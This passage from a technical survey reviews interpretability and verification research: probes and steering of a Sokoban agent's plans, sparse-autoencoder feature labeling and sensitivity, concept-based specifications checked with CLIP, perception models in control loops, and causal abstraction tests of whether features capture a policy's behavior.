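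Predicate abstraction needs each predicate's truth value before and after each transition. The transition test would therefore have to include two copies of the network up to the chosen layer and a description of the image that each state produces. Vinzent and colleagues needed neither because their predicates are inequalities on the network's inputs. The studies of agents below instead estimate agreement on recorded or sampled states. Their figures, such as the 99% in the robot's recording, therefore hold only for the kinds of states in the sample.

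### Reading and changing an agent's plan in Sokoban

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. Some pushes are irreversible and make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent trained by trial and error, without an explicit model of the game, forms plans internally. The agent's network has three layers with memory. Each layer stores 32 activations for every square and updates them three times before each move.

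The researchers defined two concepts for each square. "Agent approach direction" is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and "box push direction" is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Both take one of five values: up, down, left, right or never. The labels depend on the agent's later moves, so the researchers could assign them only after an episode had ended.

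They then trained linear probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. The smallest probe takes as input only the 32 activations stored for one square. It scores each of the five values and picks the one with the highest score, so it needs no threshold. It has only 160 parameters, which leaves it little capacity to compute the plan by itself.

Most squares have the value "never", which makes accuracy misleading. A baseline probe that receives only the visible contents of the square predicts "never" almost everywhere. For box pushes, 93% of these predictions are correct, although the probe finds no upward, downward or leftward pushes. Bush and colleagues therefore report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and are low if either one is low. The table gives the smallest probe's F1 score, averaged over the four directions. It also shows how often the researchers could change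 the agent's plan by changing its activations.

| Concept | Layer | Average F1 for the four directions | Plan changed with the probe's vectors | Plan changed with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | 1 | 0.76 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent approach direction | 2 | 0.82 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Agent approach direction | 3 | 0.82 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box push direction | 1 | 0.84 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
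| Box push direction | 2 | 0.92 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Box push direction | 3 | 0.84 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

For these interventions, the researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. At every step, the researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations of the squares on the short route. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent had moved past that point. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

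Random vectors of similar size changed the plan in up to a third of cases, so a steering result means little without such a control. The probe's vectors were much more effective, which is good evidence that the agent uses these concepts when it acts. Weak interventions had little effect, and very strong ones pushed the activations outside their normal range and stopped working.

In another set of 200 levels, the agent blocks a corridor by pushing the nearest box onto its target too soon. It solves none of these levels unless it gets extra time before its first move. Adding the right vectors let it solve such levels without the extra time.

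The probes read the box-push concept most accurately in layer 2, but changing the concept worked best in layer 3. An engineer who chooses a layer by probe accuracy alone may therefore pick one where the concept has less influence on the agent's actions.

These read-outs are good, but not accurate enough for a verifier. When the layer 2 read-out predicts that a box will move up from a square, it is right 91% of the time, and it finds 92% of such pushes. A predicate like "the agent plans to push this box to that target" depends on every square along the route. If the read-out were right 92% of the time on each square and the errors were independent, it would get a whole five-square route right only 66% of the time. Bush and colleagues also found that the decoded plans often have flaws, such as a missing arrow on one square.

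The truth values of these read-outs also depend on the network's memory. When the agent had to wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate, though nothing on the board had changed. In some levels without the agent on the board, a plan appeared in the activations and later vanished. A verifier would therefore have to treat the read-outs as predicates of both the board and the network's memory. It also couldn't replace them with the concepts they are named after, because whether the agent will push a box up, for example, depends on the rest of the run, which the verifier is trying to analyze.

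### Matching features to lists of concepts

In Sokoban, the researchers chose the concepts and trained a probe for each. One can also start with the network's own units and search for a concept that fits each one. Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025) did this in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* for agents that play Blackjack or land a simulated spacecraft. They began with simple true-or-false concepts, such as "the player's cards add up to 17", and combined up to five of them with "and", "or" and "not". They counted a neuron as on when its activation was above 0, and searched for the formula that best matched it over 10,000 sampled states. They measured the match with the Jaccard score, which is the number of states where the neuron is on and the formula is true, divided by the number where at least one of these holds.

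In the Blackjack network, one neuron matches "the player has 17 to 21" with a score of 0.92, and another matches "the dealer shows 7 to 10" with 0.89. The lowest of the five reported scores is 0.60, for a formula that combines totals of 20 and 21, the absence of an ace, and a dealer's ten. The robot's "near" feature fires in eight of the nine near states and nowhere else, so it would score 8/9, or 0.89, but the robot still crashes.

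Jiang and colleagues also tested the matches by changing the game state. When the agent had a total of 20 against a dealer's 9, the "17 to 21" neuron was on and the agent chose to stick. When they changed the total to 14, the neuron switched off and the agent took another card. This fits the interpretation, but changing the total changes the input to the whole network, so other neurons may have caused the different choice. Interventions on the activations themselves, as in Sokoban, are better evidence of what a particular unit does.

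A concept may also be spread over several SAE features. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies this in the Game of Hidden Rules, where an agent places objects into four buckets and a hidden rule determines which bucket accepts which shape. Each episode uses one of two rules, and the agent learns which one only from accepted and rejected moves. The SAE was trained on the agent's activations, with an additional objective that encouraged its features to predict the agent's actions. A concept, such as "the agent chose bucket 2", counts as present if any feature with a precision of at least 0.8 for that concept fires.

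Recall was 100% and precision only 51% for the four bucket concepts, compared with 79% and 72% for the four shape concepts. Joining features with "or" can remove misses, but the group can be much less precise than its members because they can fire on the same correct decisions and different wrong ones. Suppose four features each fire on 100 decisions: the same 80 correct ones, plus 20 wrong ones that no other feature fires on. Each feature is 80% precise, but the group fires on 80 correct and 80 wrong decisions, so it is only 50% precise.

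Tan and colleagues also describe features that correspond to clear strategies. One fires on opening moves that put a circle in bucket 1, which is correct under one of the two rules and succeeds about half the time. Each description is based on the 64 decisions where the feature was most active, so it might not fit decisions where the feature fires more weakly.

Ahmed and colleagues dealt with this problem by making the firing level part of a feature's name. They fixed a list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closing next", before looking at any activations. For each feature, they tried several firing levels, each a fraction of the feature's highest activation during training. A pair of concept and level qualified if precision and recall both reached a set minimum and the feature had fired often enough. The qualifying pair with the highest recall became the feature's name, but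 the name counted only if it passed again on new episodes, with a precision of at least 0.9.

For OpenVLA, one of the policies Ahmed and colleagues tested, the new episodes included a task that neither the SAE nor the naming procedure had encountered. Names for both situations and decisions passed. The same procedure found no valid names for the network's neurons, its raw activations or random directions. This result is more encouraging than that of Swann and colleagues, who had earlier concluded that most SAE features in such policies fire only on a narrow set of episodes. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier study's method, which averaged the vectors of all positions into one and had a person choose each name.

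A name that passes this test can still be wrong for up to a tenth of the feature's firings. Ahmed and colleagues also built a failure monitor from the named features, and it counts a feature as on at any activation above zero. If a name passed only at a higher activation level, the monitor uses an untested predicate. In tests on a real robot whose task was to place a lid on a pot, features for holding the lid fired briefly in attempts where the robot never grasped it. These firings were the main source of confusion in the monitor's explanations.

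Steering gave mixed results. In OpenVLA, holding a named feature at a high value made the arm move in the named direction in at least 92% of steps for 12 of 14 motion concepts, up from at most 25%. In another policy, π0.5, raising a feature named for movement along +x cut that movement from 36% of steps to 6%. The same reversal occurred for every activation direction that predicted a decision in π0.5, including those found by trained probes. The feature's name is therefore a good guide to when it fires, but not to the effect of raising it.

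### Features that stay silent when their concept is present

Looking at the examples that activate a feature can reveal false positives but not misses, because the examples where the feature should have activated but didn't are not among them. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) introduces a test for such misses in language models. A second language model reads 15 texts that activate a feature and writes ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activate it.

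The test was applied to an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with very high interpretability scores, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human judges compared 62 new texts that had failed to activate the intended feature with that feature's original examples, without knowing which texts were which. They rated 79% of the new texts indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for texts that did activate the feature. Most of the misses are therefore failures of the features rather than of the test.

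Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. A typical feature in the million-feature SAEs missed about one in seven texts that should have activated it. True sensitivity may be lower, because the researchers excluded rare features and those that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. These exclusions removed 79% of features in the million-feature SAEs.

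Rare features matter for safety because dangerous situations are usually rare. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, focused on features that fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs. They tested whether these features in TopK SAEs stay on when a text is rephrased without changing its meaning. In GPT-2, the average sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.65 to 0.50 as k rose from 32 to 128, while reconstruction, the usual measure of SAE quality, improved.

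Rephrasing can switch a feature off because a feature counts as on only if it ranks in the top k, and many rare features only just make it. With k set to 128, one feature ranked 128th, then fell to 155th after rephrasing and switched off. Of the firings closest to the cutoff, 94% disappeared after rephrasing, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. An engineer could therefore use distance from the cutoff to identify which truth values are likely to be unstable.

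The two studies differ on what makes features less sensitive. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity falls as the dictionary grows and rises slightly when more features are active at once. Huang and colleagues found that, for rare features, dictionary size makes almost no difference and sensitivity falls when more features are active. The studies used different tests and mostly different kinds of SAE, so both findings may be correct.

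Huang and colleagues also changed the training so that a feature active on a text must outrank its closest competitors on a rephrased version. On new texts, this raised the sensitivity of GPT-2's rare features from 0.47 to 0.56 with almost no loss in reconstruction. Sensitivity rose only from 0.93 to 0.95 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and did not improve for Gemma 2 9B. After the change, rare features in GPT-2 still switched off on 44% of rephrased texts.

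Some misses are systematic. A general feature often fails to activate on the part of its concept that a more specific feature covers, which researchers call absorption. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) presents a derivation by Chanin and colleagues that shows why training rewards absorption. Suppose a network represents "person" and "wheelchair" by perpendicular unit vectors w₁ and w₂, and every wheelchair in the training data has a person in it. The activation is then w₁ for a person on foot and w₁ + w₂ for a person in a wheelchair.

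An SAE with the directions w₁ and w₂ needs both features at strength 1 to reconstruct w₁ + w₂, for a total of 2. An SAE with the directions w₁ and (w₁ + w₂)/√2 can reconstruct it with the second feature alone, at strength √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but a training penalty on total strength favors the second SAE. In that SAE, the feature for people on foot does not activate for anyone in a wheelchair. An engineer who looked only at the examples that activate it would see people in all of them and label it "person". In the language model tests that the survey covers, average absorption rates reached about 0.35 and rose with dictionary size and sparsity.

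A general feature can also disappear entirely. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into separate features for commas, periods and question marks. In the terms of *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), the set of inputs that activate the broad feature is roughly the union of several sets that barely overlap. An engineer could rebuild the concept by joining the narrow features with "or", but would first have to find them all. The combined predicate would also accumulate the false positives of each feature, as in the Game of Hidden Rules.

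Several newer designs are meant to prevent these problems. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of different sizes together, which keeps general features alongside specific ones. *Tree SAE* (2026) arranges features in a hierarchy, and *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty when several features carry the same information. These designs may reduce absorption without removing other misses. Tian and colleagues tested seven types of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, whose sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew.

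### No single correct list of features

If every SAE eventually found the same basic features, an engineer could treat them as the units the network itself uses. Leask and colleagues tested this by checking whether SAE features are complete (none are missing) and atomic (none can be divided further).

Researchers tested whether SAEs are complete by adding features from larger SAEs to smaller ones. Reconstruction improves if the added feature carries information the smaller SAE lacked, and gets worse if the smaller SAE already had that information. An SAE for GPT-2 with 1,536 features contained 657 that had no close match in one with 768, including a feature that fires on the phrase "make sure". A particular SAE may therefore have no feature for a given concept, in which case an engineer can train a probe for it instead.

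To test whether features are atomic, researchers trained a second SAE on the directions of 49,152 features from the first. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that include science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. To check these breakdowns, they gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature out of five. The model chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts only approximated the original directions, explaining 55% of their variance.

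The sparsity penalty helps explain why larger dictionaries combine concepts. With three colors and three shapes, a small SAE can use six features and activate two for each object. A larger one can use nine features, one for each combination such as "blue square", and activate only one per object. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is correct for every purpose and that researchers should choose one to suit their task.

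This isn't a serious problem for auxiliary predicates. The six features and the nine features distinguish the same nine kinds of object, so they produce the same abstract states and allow the same proofs.

When a specification uses an SAE feature as a predicate, the choice of SAE can change what a proof means. Two SAEs may each have a feature labeled "person ahead", but only one of those features may fire for people in wheelchairs. Even retraining an SAE at the same size can change which features are available. When Ahmed and colleagues trained two SAEs on OpenVLA from different random starting points, the SAEs shared 81% to 83% of their named features. A safety claim that uses such a feature therefore has to specify the exact SAE, position and threshold, and an engineer who changes any of them has to test the label again.

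## Writing and proving specifications in human concepts

An engineer can start from a word such as "wheels" and measure how strongly a network represents it, instead of labeling the network's features one at a time. In 2024, Mangal and colleagues built a specification language called Con_spec on this idea. They tried it on an image classifier, which labels one picture at a time, so their proofs cover single outputs rather than an agent's runs. Con_spec is still an early demonstration that people can state a property of a vision network in ordinary words and give it to a solver.

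### A language for comparing concepts

Con_spec has two basic statements about an image x. The statement predict(x, c) is true when c is the classifier's highest-scoring class. The strength predicate "wheels > ears" is true when the network represents wheels more strongly than ears in x. Users combine these statements with "not", "and" and "or". A typical specification is

predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

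which requires that whenever the network outputs "truck", it represents wheels more strongly than ears. Mangal and colleagues regard such properties as formal explanations, because they test whether the network chooses "truck" for the right reasons.

A specification can also state which classes are allowed given the concepts in an image. For example, an image with metal and wheels but no ears should be classified as a truck or a car. Con_spec counts a concept as present if it is stronger than every other concept on a list. If the list contained all concepts, no image could have both "metallic" and "wheels", because each would have to be stronger than the other, and every network would satisfy the rule trivially. Mangal and colleagues therefore usually compare a concept only with those that are irrelevant to the image, but this requires someone to know which concepts are irrelevant before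 the network has classified the image.

Comparisons need no threshold, which removes one of the choices in a read-out. However, "wheels > ears" can be true of a picture that contains neither. Checking that a scene resembles a person more than a tree is therefore not enough for a braking rule, which depends on whether a person is there.

### Taking the concepts from CLIP

Whether a strength predicate is true depends on a concept representation map, rep, which assigns each concept a function from images to numbers. "Wheels > ears" means that rep(wheels)(x) > rep(ears)(x) for an image x. Any function from images to numbers can represent a concept, including a separate neural network like the stop-sign detector of Xie and colleagues. Their method works only if that detector is adequate, and they suggest that certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply such detectors.

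Mangal and colleagues use CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns an image or a text into an embedding, here a vector of 512 numbers, and its training makes the embeddings of an image and its caption point in similar directions. The researchers can therefore find the direction q for "metallic" without labeling images by hand. They average the embeddings of dozens of captions containing the word, such as "a photo of a metallic object". The strength of the concept in an image with embedding z is the cosine similarity z·q/(‖z‖‖q‖).

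So far, this measures how CLIP represents the image. To apply it to the classifier, Mangal and colleagues split the classifier into an encoder, which turns the image into an embedding w, and a head, which turns w into a class. They then fit an affine map, Mw + d, from the classifier's embeddings to CLIP's, choosing the matrix M and offset d to minimize the average squared distance between Mw + d and CLIP's embedding of the same image. The strength of a concept in the classifier is then the cosine similarity between Mw + d and q.

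With this definition, the class and all the concept strengths depend on the image only through w. Mangal and colleagues use this to prove that, for a classifier f, a set of images B and a specification e,

(f, rep, B) ⊨ e ⇔ (f_head, rep′, f_enc(B)) ⊨ e

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", rep′ is the concept map applied directly to embeddings, and f_enc(B) is the set of embeddings that the images in B produce. Each basic statement has the same truth value for an image as for its embedding, and combining statements with "not", "and" and "or" preserves this. A verifier can therefore check the small head and ignore both the classifier's encoder and CLIP's. But computing f_enc(B) exactly would require analyzing the encoder, so Mangal and colleagues instead choose a region of embeddings directly.

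### How the solver checks a property

The solver checks the truck property by searching the region for an embedding that the head classifies as a truck but in which ears are at least as strong as wheels. The search involves only linear inequalities, because the classifier's head is a single linear layer and ‖z‖, which makes cosine similarity nonlinear, cancels from both sides of the comparison. The solver also computes the violation measure ε, the largest margin by which the strength of ears can exceed that of wheels.

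A small example shows how much the choice of region matters. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, w = (a, b), and the map to CLIP leaves them unchanged. The direction for wheels is (1, 0) and the direction for ears is (0.6, 0.8). After ‖w‖ cancels, the strengths are a and 0.6a + 0.8b, so "wheels > ears" holds when a > 2b. The head outputs "truck" when a ≥ b. The embeddings of three truck photos, (3, 1), (4, 1.2) and (6, 2.5), all satisfy the property.

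| Region | Worst embedding | Ears minus wheels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box around all three photos | (3, 2.5) | 0.8 | Violated |
| Box around the first two | (3, 1.2) | −0.24 | Proved |
| Box around the third alone | (6, 2.5) | −0.4 | Proved for one embedding |

The counterexample (3, 2.5) combines the a value of one photo with the b value of another, and perhaps no photo produces it. A fourth truck photo with the embedding (7, 4) would violate the property but lie outside all three boxes.

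### The results for trucks and cars

The case study uses RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 photos in ten classes, annotated for 18 attributes such as "wheels", "hairy" and "metallic". Mangal and colleagues treat an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images have it. Trucks have six relevant attributes, and pairing each with the 12 irrelevant ones gives 72 strength predicates. The ten classes together give 522 predicates.

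The classifier, a ResNet18 network, correctly classifies 96.73% of test images, and CLIP correctly classifies 98.79%. The affine map has an R² of 0.786, so it accounts for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings. The researchers attempted proofs only for predicates that hold on more than 95% of training images, and each linear program took at most a few seconds to solve.

They chose the regions in three ways. Each region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each of the 512 numbers in an embedding:

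- **A1** is the smallest box around all images that the network classifies as, say, trucks.
- **A2** is the smallest box around those it classifies correctly.
- **A3** is a set of smaller boxes, each around images that produce the same pattern of neuron activity. There were 11 such boxes for trucks and 10 for cars.

A2 gave lower violations than A1 for every property, and the A3 boxes gave lower violations overall than either. For trucks, "rectangular > patterned" came closest to holding, while "wheels > colored-eyes" had a high violation. Different A3 boxes satisfied different properties, so the network may represent different groups of trucks in different ways.

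Two truck boxes and one car box had no violations, but each contains only a single embedding, so the proof amounts to evaluating the network on one input. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions and compare their results to local robustness proofs.

They also verified CLIP as a classifier, using boxes centered on each class's average embedding. The solver found a counterexample to each of the 37 truck properties and 32 car properties, even when the box extended only a quarter of a standard deviation from the average in each dimension. The violation was about 0.3 in these boxes and about 6 in boxes that extended two standard deviations. The solver works with the formula after ‖z‖ has canceled out, so these violations aren't differences in cosine similarity.

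### What the boxes contain and leave out

A box around real embeddings also contains many combinations of values that no real image produces. These combinations cause false alarms, much like the spurious counterexamples of predicate abstraction. Mangal and colleagues attribute many of the violations they found to such combinations, and they describe defining a region that contains only realistic inputs as an open challenge.

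Real images outside the box are a more serious problem, because the proof does not cover them. For each of the 512 numbers, a new image from the same source has a 2/(n + 1) chance of falling outside the range of n earlier images. RIVAL10 has about 2,100 training images per class, so a new image is out of range on an average of 512 × 2/2,101 ≈ 0.49 numbers. If the numbers varied independently, roughly 39% of new images would fall outside the box, but correlations between the numbers probably make the true share smaller. With a box around only 100 images, a new image would be out of range on an average of about ten numbers, so the box could exclude nearly all new images. Smaller boxes make proofs easier to find but cover fewer real images.

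An engineer could check whether each new embedding lies in the box, but evaluating the property itself on that embedding would be just as easy.

### Whose concepts the proof is about

Mangal and colleagues state that their verification is sound only relative to the concept map. They also show that the two embedding spaces are not faithfully aligned, because Mw + d does not equal CLIP's embedding for every image. In one example, the classifier misclassifies a plane as a ship. CLIP classifies the photo correctly from its own embedding but outputs "ship" when given the mapped embedding. The same happens with a ship that the classifier misclassifies as a frog.

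They reply that faithful alignment isn't necessary. They define the concepts through the affine map, so they can test that definition directly, and they attempt proofs only for concepts that CLIP represents well. This answers the logical objection, since the predicates have definite truth conditions even where the map is inaccurate. But those conditions concern the classifier's embedding, not the scene. In the plane example, the mapped embedding may accurately reflect the classifier's mistake, which would make it a poor guide to the scene.

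Their statistical test measures how often the expected predicates hold on test images of each class. For trucks, the rates were consistently high except for predicates involving "text". However, the test checks predicates against each image's class rather than its content. A concept map that recognized only trucks and assigned wheels and metal to all of them would get a perfect score, even on photos where the wheels are hidden. A correct map might score lower, because an attribute can be relevant to a class even if almost 30% of its images lack it. RIVAL10 has attribute labels for each image, so researchers could measure accuracy directly against those labels.

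*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) provides a harder test. Most of the team had worked on Con_spec, and they used the same classifier and kind of map but replaced proofs with statistics. The classifier got 163 test images wrong, and CLIP got 145 of them right. For 61 of the 145, CLIP's classifier also failed when given the mapped embedding, which suggests that the error arose in the encoder. For the other 84, CLIP's classifier gave the right class, which suggests that the error arose in the head.

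To check this diagnosis, Hu and colleagues damaged known parts of the network by randomizing some weights. The method attributed most errors to the correct part when they damaged neurons throughout the encoder or only in the head. But when they damaged only one block of the encoder, it attributed 3,064 errors to the head and 1,183 to the encoder. The mapped concepts therefore do not always reliably show where the network went wrong.

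Hu and colleagues also altered the images by at most 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel value, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%. Among the altered images that it misclassified as trucks, most of the relevant truck predicates were true, so the property "predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears" can hold for a photo of a frog. Checking this property can detect a head that contradicts the embedding, but not an encoder that produces the wrong embedding.

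Restricting a specification to well-represented concepts helps only if engineers know when a concept is well represented. Hu and colleagues found that CLIP's accuracy fell to 14.8% under changes in brightness, so a concept that CLIP represents well in ordinary photos may fail at night. The restriction also leaves parts of a specification unproved. The CLIP experiment included only 37 of the 72 candidate truck properties.

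"Person ahead" might be one of the concepts left out, since it combines an object with a location. Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025), in *Fighting AI with AI*, note that vision-language models still struggle with complex spatial relationships. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) formally examines how CLIP's embedding space represents objects, their attributes and their layout, and concludes that CLIP is not ideal.

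### Later work on concepts in classifiers

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, look for small sets of concepts that are enough to preserve a prediction. They test each set by erasing the other concepts from the mapped embedding, converting the result back to the classifier's space and running the head. They also subtract the average embedding to remove a bias in comparisons based on raw CLIP embeddings. Image and text embeddings lie in separate cones, and the component that all images share can favor one concept over another regardless of what the picture shows.

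To guarantee that a set of concepts is sufficient, they would have to test every combination of the other concepts in a vocabulary of 150 to 300. They test only the case in which all the others are absent and assume that adding a concept never changes the prediction. When they added random concepts, the prediction stayed the same in 53% to 99% of checks, depending on the network and the class, so these explanations are estimates and don't prove sufficiency for every combination.

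Some of the concepts were also odd. One explanation for the class "ship" included sausage along with boat, wreck and sea. The VGG19 networks had the most implausible explanations, and Canizales and colleagues suspect the linear maps, rather than the networks themselves, may be responsible. If so, a poor alignment between embedding spaces can look like a fault in the network.

### Perception inside a control loop

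For an agent, a verifier also has to connect each image to the action that follows and to the next image. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to extending the Con_spec work in this direction, and three of its authors had worked on Con_spec. The paper analyzes an experimental system that steers an airplane along a taxiway. The system's vision network, Boeing's TaxiNet, estimates the plane's heading and its distance from the centerline.

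Watson and colleagues replace the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. For each true state s and estimate y, the table gives the share of images taken in state s for which the network outputs y. The table, the controller and the plane's motion together form a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) had already replaced perception with a probabilistic component. Watson and colleagues add separate tables for bright and dark conditions, because TaxiNet's heading estimates are right for 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones.

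The results below cover two periods of 20 steps each. They assume that the plane starts centered and straight with at least 90% probability.

| Lighting | Highest probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

Splitting the data by a human concept changes the risk estimate substantially. The estimate from the combined data is about ten times too high for constant bright light and far too low for constant darkness. However, people sorted the images into "bright" and "dark", so the method doesn't read the concept out of the network or use a specification like those in Con_spec. The method also assumes that the network's errors are drawn independently at each step. If the same patch of glare caused errors for ten steps in a row, the true risk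 could be higher than the estimate.

Watson and colleagues also bound the risk of failure when the lighting changes between periods. Suppose every period preserves a certain condition on the state probabilities, and the chance of failure in each period is at most ε when that condition holds. Then the chance of failure over k periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, regardless of the order in which the lighting changes. With ε = 1%, this bound reaches 63% after 100 periods, so even a small risk per period gives only a weak guarantee over long use.

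Approximating perception is a common workaround. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) explains that this approach moves the problem from images to a smaller space of states. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds its approximation from sample runs, then tests whether the guarantee still holds in a deployment setting. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) passes sampled starting states through a surrogate for perception, the controller and the physical dynamics to find unsafe runs. For groups of starting states without a confirmed failure, it computes bounds on the states the system can reach. These methods define danger in terms of physical states, so the safety property doesn't need visual concepts. However, they leave open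 whether the approximation matches the real camera and network.

*LEAP* (2026) puts a proof checker into a robot's control loop. Vision models estimate depth and outline objects, and a language-model agent uses the results to form beliefs about the scene. LEAP turns these beliefs and a model of the robot into facts in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It can be set to carry out only certified plans, and it updates its beliefs after each one. As with Con_spec, the certificate depends on the facts being true.

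None of these studies places a network with a Con_spec-style specification inside a control loop. One way would be to use the specification as a contract, a requirement on the perception component that is enough to make the whole system safe. For the braking robot, the contract could be that the network outputs "brake" for every image the camera can produce at a distance of 3 or less. The earlier proof would then apply without a model of the network's errors. But verifying the contract would require a region that contains all those images, and the boxes around recorded embeddings do not provide one.

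## Whether the features capture what the policy acts on

A solver can check a policy network with a few dozen neurons per layer, but not a large vision network. For a large network, one alternative is to describe the policy in terms of its features, for example "brake when the near feature is on", and verify that description. The proof applies to the agent only if the description gives the same actions as the policy, and the degree to which it does is called behavioral faithfulness. This differs from label accuracy, because how well a feature matches its label does not determine how much it affects the policy's actions. For example, a feature can match its label perfectly and have no effect on any action.

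### Present, used and sufficient

A probe might read the obstacle's color correctly every time from an activation in the braking robot's network, even if the policy never uses color. Raising another activation, which records "near", might make the robot brake, but the policy may also depend on speed, as it did when motion blur distorted the camera image. Showing that "near" is sufficient requires discarding everything else in the activations and checking that the robot still acts the same way.

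| Claim | Test | What remains open if the test succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | Train a probe to read the concept | Whether the policy uses it |
| The policy uses the information | Change the feature and watch the action | Whether other things matter too, and whether the change works through a route the policy normally uses |
| The listed features are sufficient | Rebuild the activations from those features alone and compare actions | Whether the actions also match in untested states |

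*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adopts a common set of conditions for saying that an internal state represents a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. None of these conditions requires a complete list of what the system uses, but a verifier that replaces the network with a description needs one. The interventions on the Sokoban agent's plans, for instance, are good evidence that the agent uses the two concepts the researchers chose, but it may also use others.

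### Causal abstraction

Researchers can also use interventions to test a description of a whole computation. Causal abstraction is the theory behind such tests. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a task from psychology, in which a subject sees two pairs of objects and must decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. The test has four steps:

1. **Write a high-level model.** Let B₁ be 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if not, and define B₂ the same way for the second pair. The output C is 1 if B₁ = B₂.
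2. **Map its variables to activations.** In a small hand-built network with inputs x₁ to x₄, two neurons compute max(x₁ − x₂, 0) and max(x₂ − x₁, 0). They are equal exactly when x₁ = x₂, so the map sets B₁ to 1 when they are equal. Two more neurons do the same for x₃, x₄ and B₂.
3. **Perform interchange interventions.** Run the network on a "source" input, copy the activations that correspond to a variable, and paste them into a run on a different "base" input. Make the same swap in the high-level model.
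4. **Compare the outputs.** They must agree for every choice of inputs and variables.

For example, in the base input (0, 0, 0, 1), only the first pair matches, so C = 0. In the source input (0, 0, 1, 1), both pairs match. Copying B₂ from the source changes C to 1 in the high-level model. In the network, pasting the source activations replaces 0 and 1 with 0 and 0, and the output changes in the same way.

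The general condition is τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)). Here Lᵢ is the network under intervention i, ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the high-level model H, and τ maps the network's activations to values of the high-level variables.

Trained networks rarely have particular neurons dedicated to one variable. In a network trained on the pairs task, Geiger and other colleagues found no match between variables and sets of neurons, but they found one after rotating the space of activations in a hidden layer. Their method, distributed alignment search, learns a rotation under which the interventions have the effects that the high-level model predicts.

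*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that perfect agreement is rare in large networks, so researchers studying them aim for approximate abstraction. They usually measure agreement by the share of interchange interventions that have the same effect in both models, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls interchange intervention accuracy.

This accuracy can be high even when the high-level model mispredicts the policy in a dangerous state. The robot with motion blur brakes when n = 4 − d − v/2 is positive, and the high-level model is "brake when near". Pairing each of the 18 possible source states with each of the 18 possible base states gives 324 interventions on n. The policy and the high-level model disagree only in the 18 interventions whose source is d = 3, v = 2, the state that leads to the crash, so the accuracy is 94%.

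### How flexible the map may be

The result of the test also depends on which maps researchers allow. Some networks may store information in ways that no rotation can separate, so researchers have a reason to allow more complex maps. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that allowing every map makes the test uninformative, because any network that solves a task then matches any algorithm for that task perfectly under some map. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs form a countable set, that each layer retains enough information to tell all inputs apart, that some activation in each layer can produce each output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm. Roughly, a sufficiently complex map can identify the input from the activations, calculate what the algorithm would do, and choose activations that produce that output,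 so the researcher credits the network with a computation that the map performs.

Their experiments support this explanation. In one task, a language model reads that one of two people gave something away and must name the recipient. When the maps were complex, models with random weights matched the proposed algorithm in 100% of interventions, even though these models can't do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect agreement only in a fully trained model.

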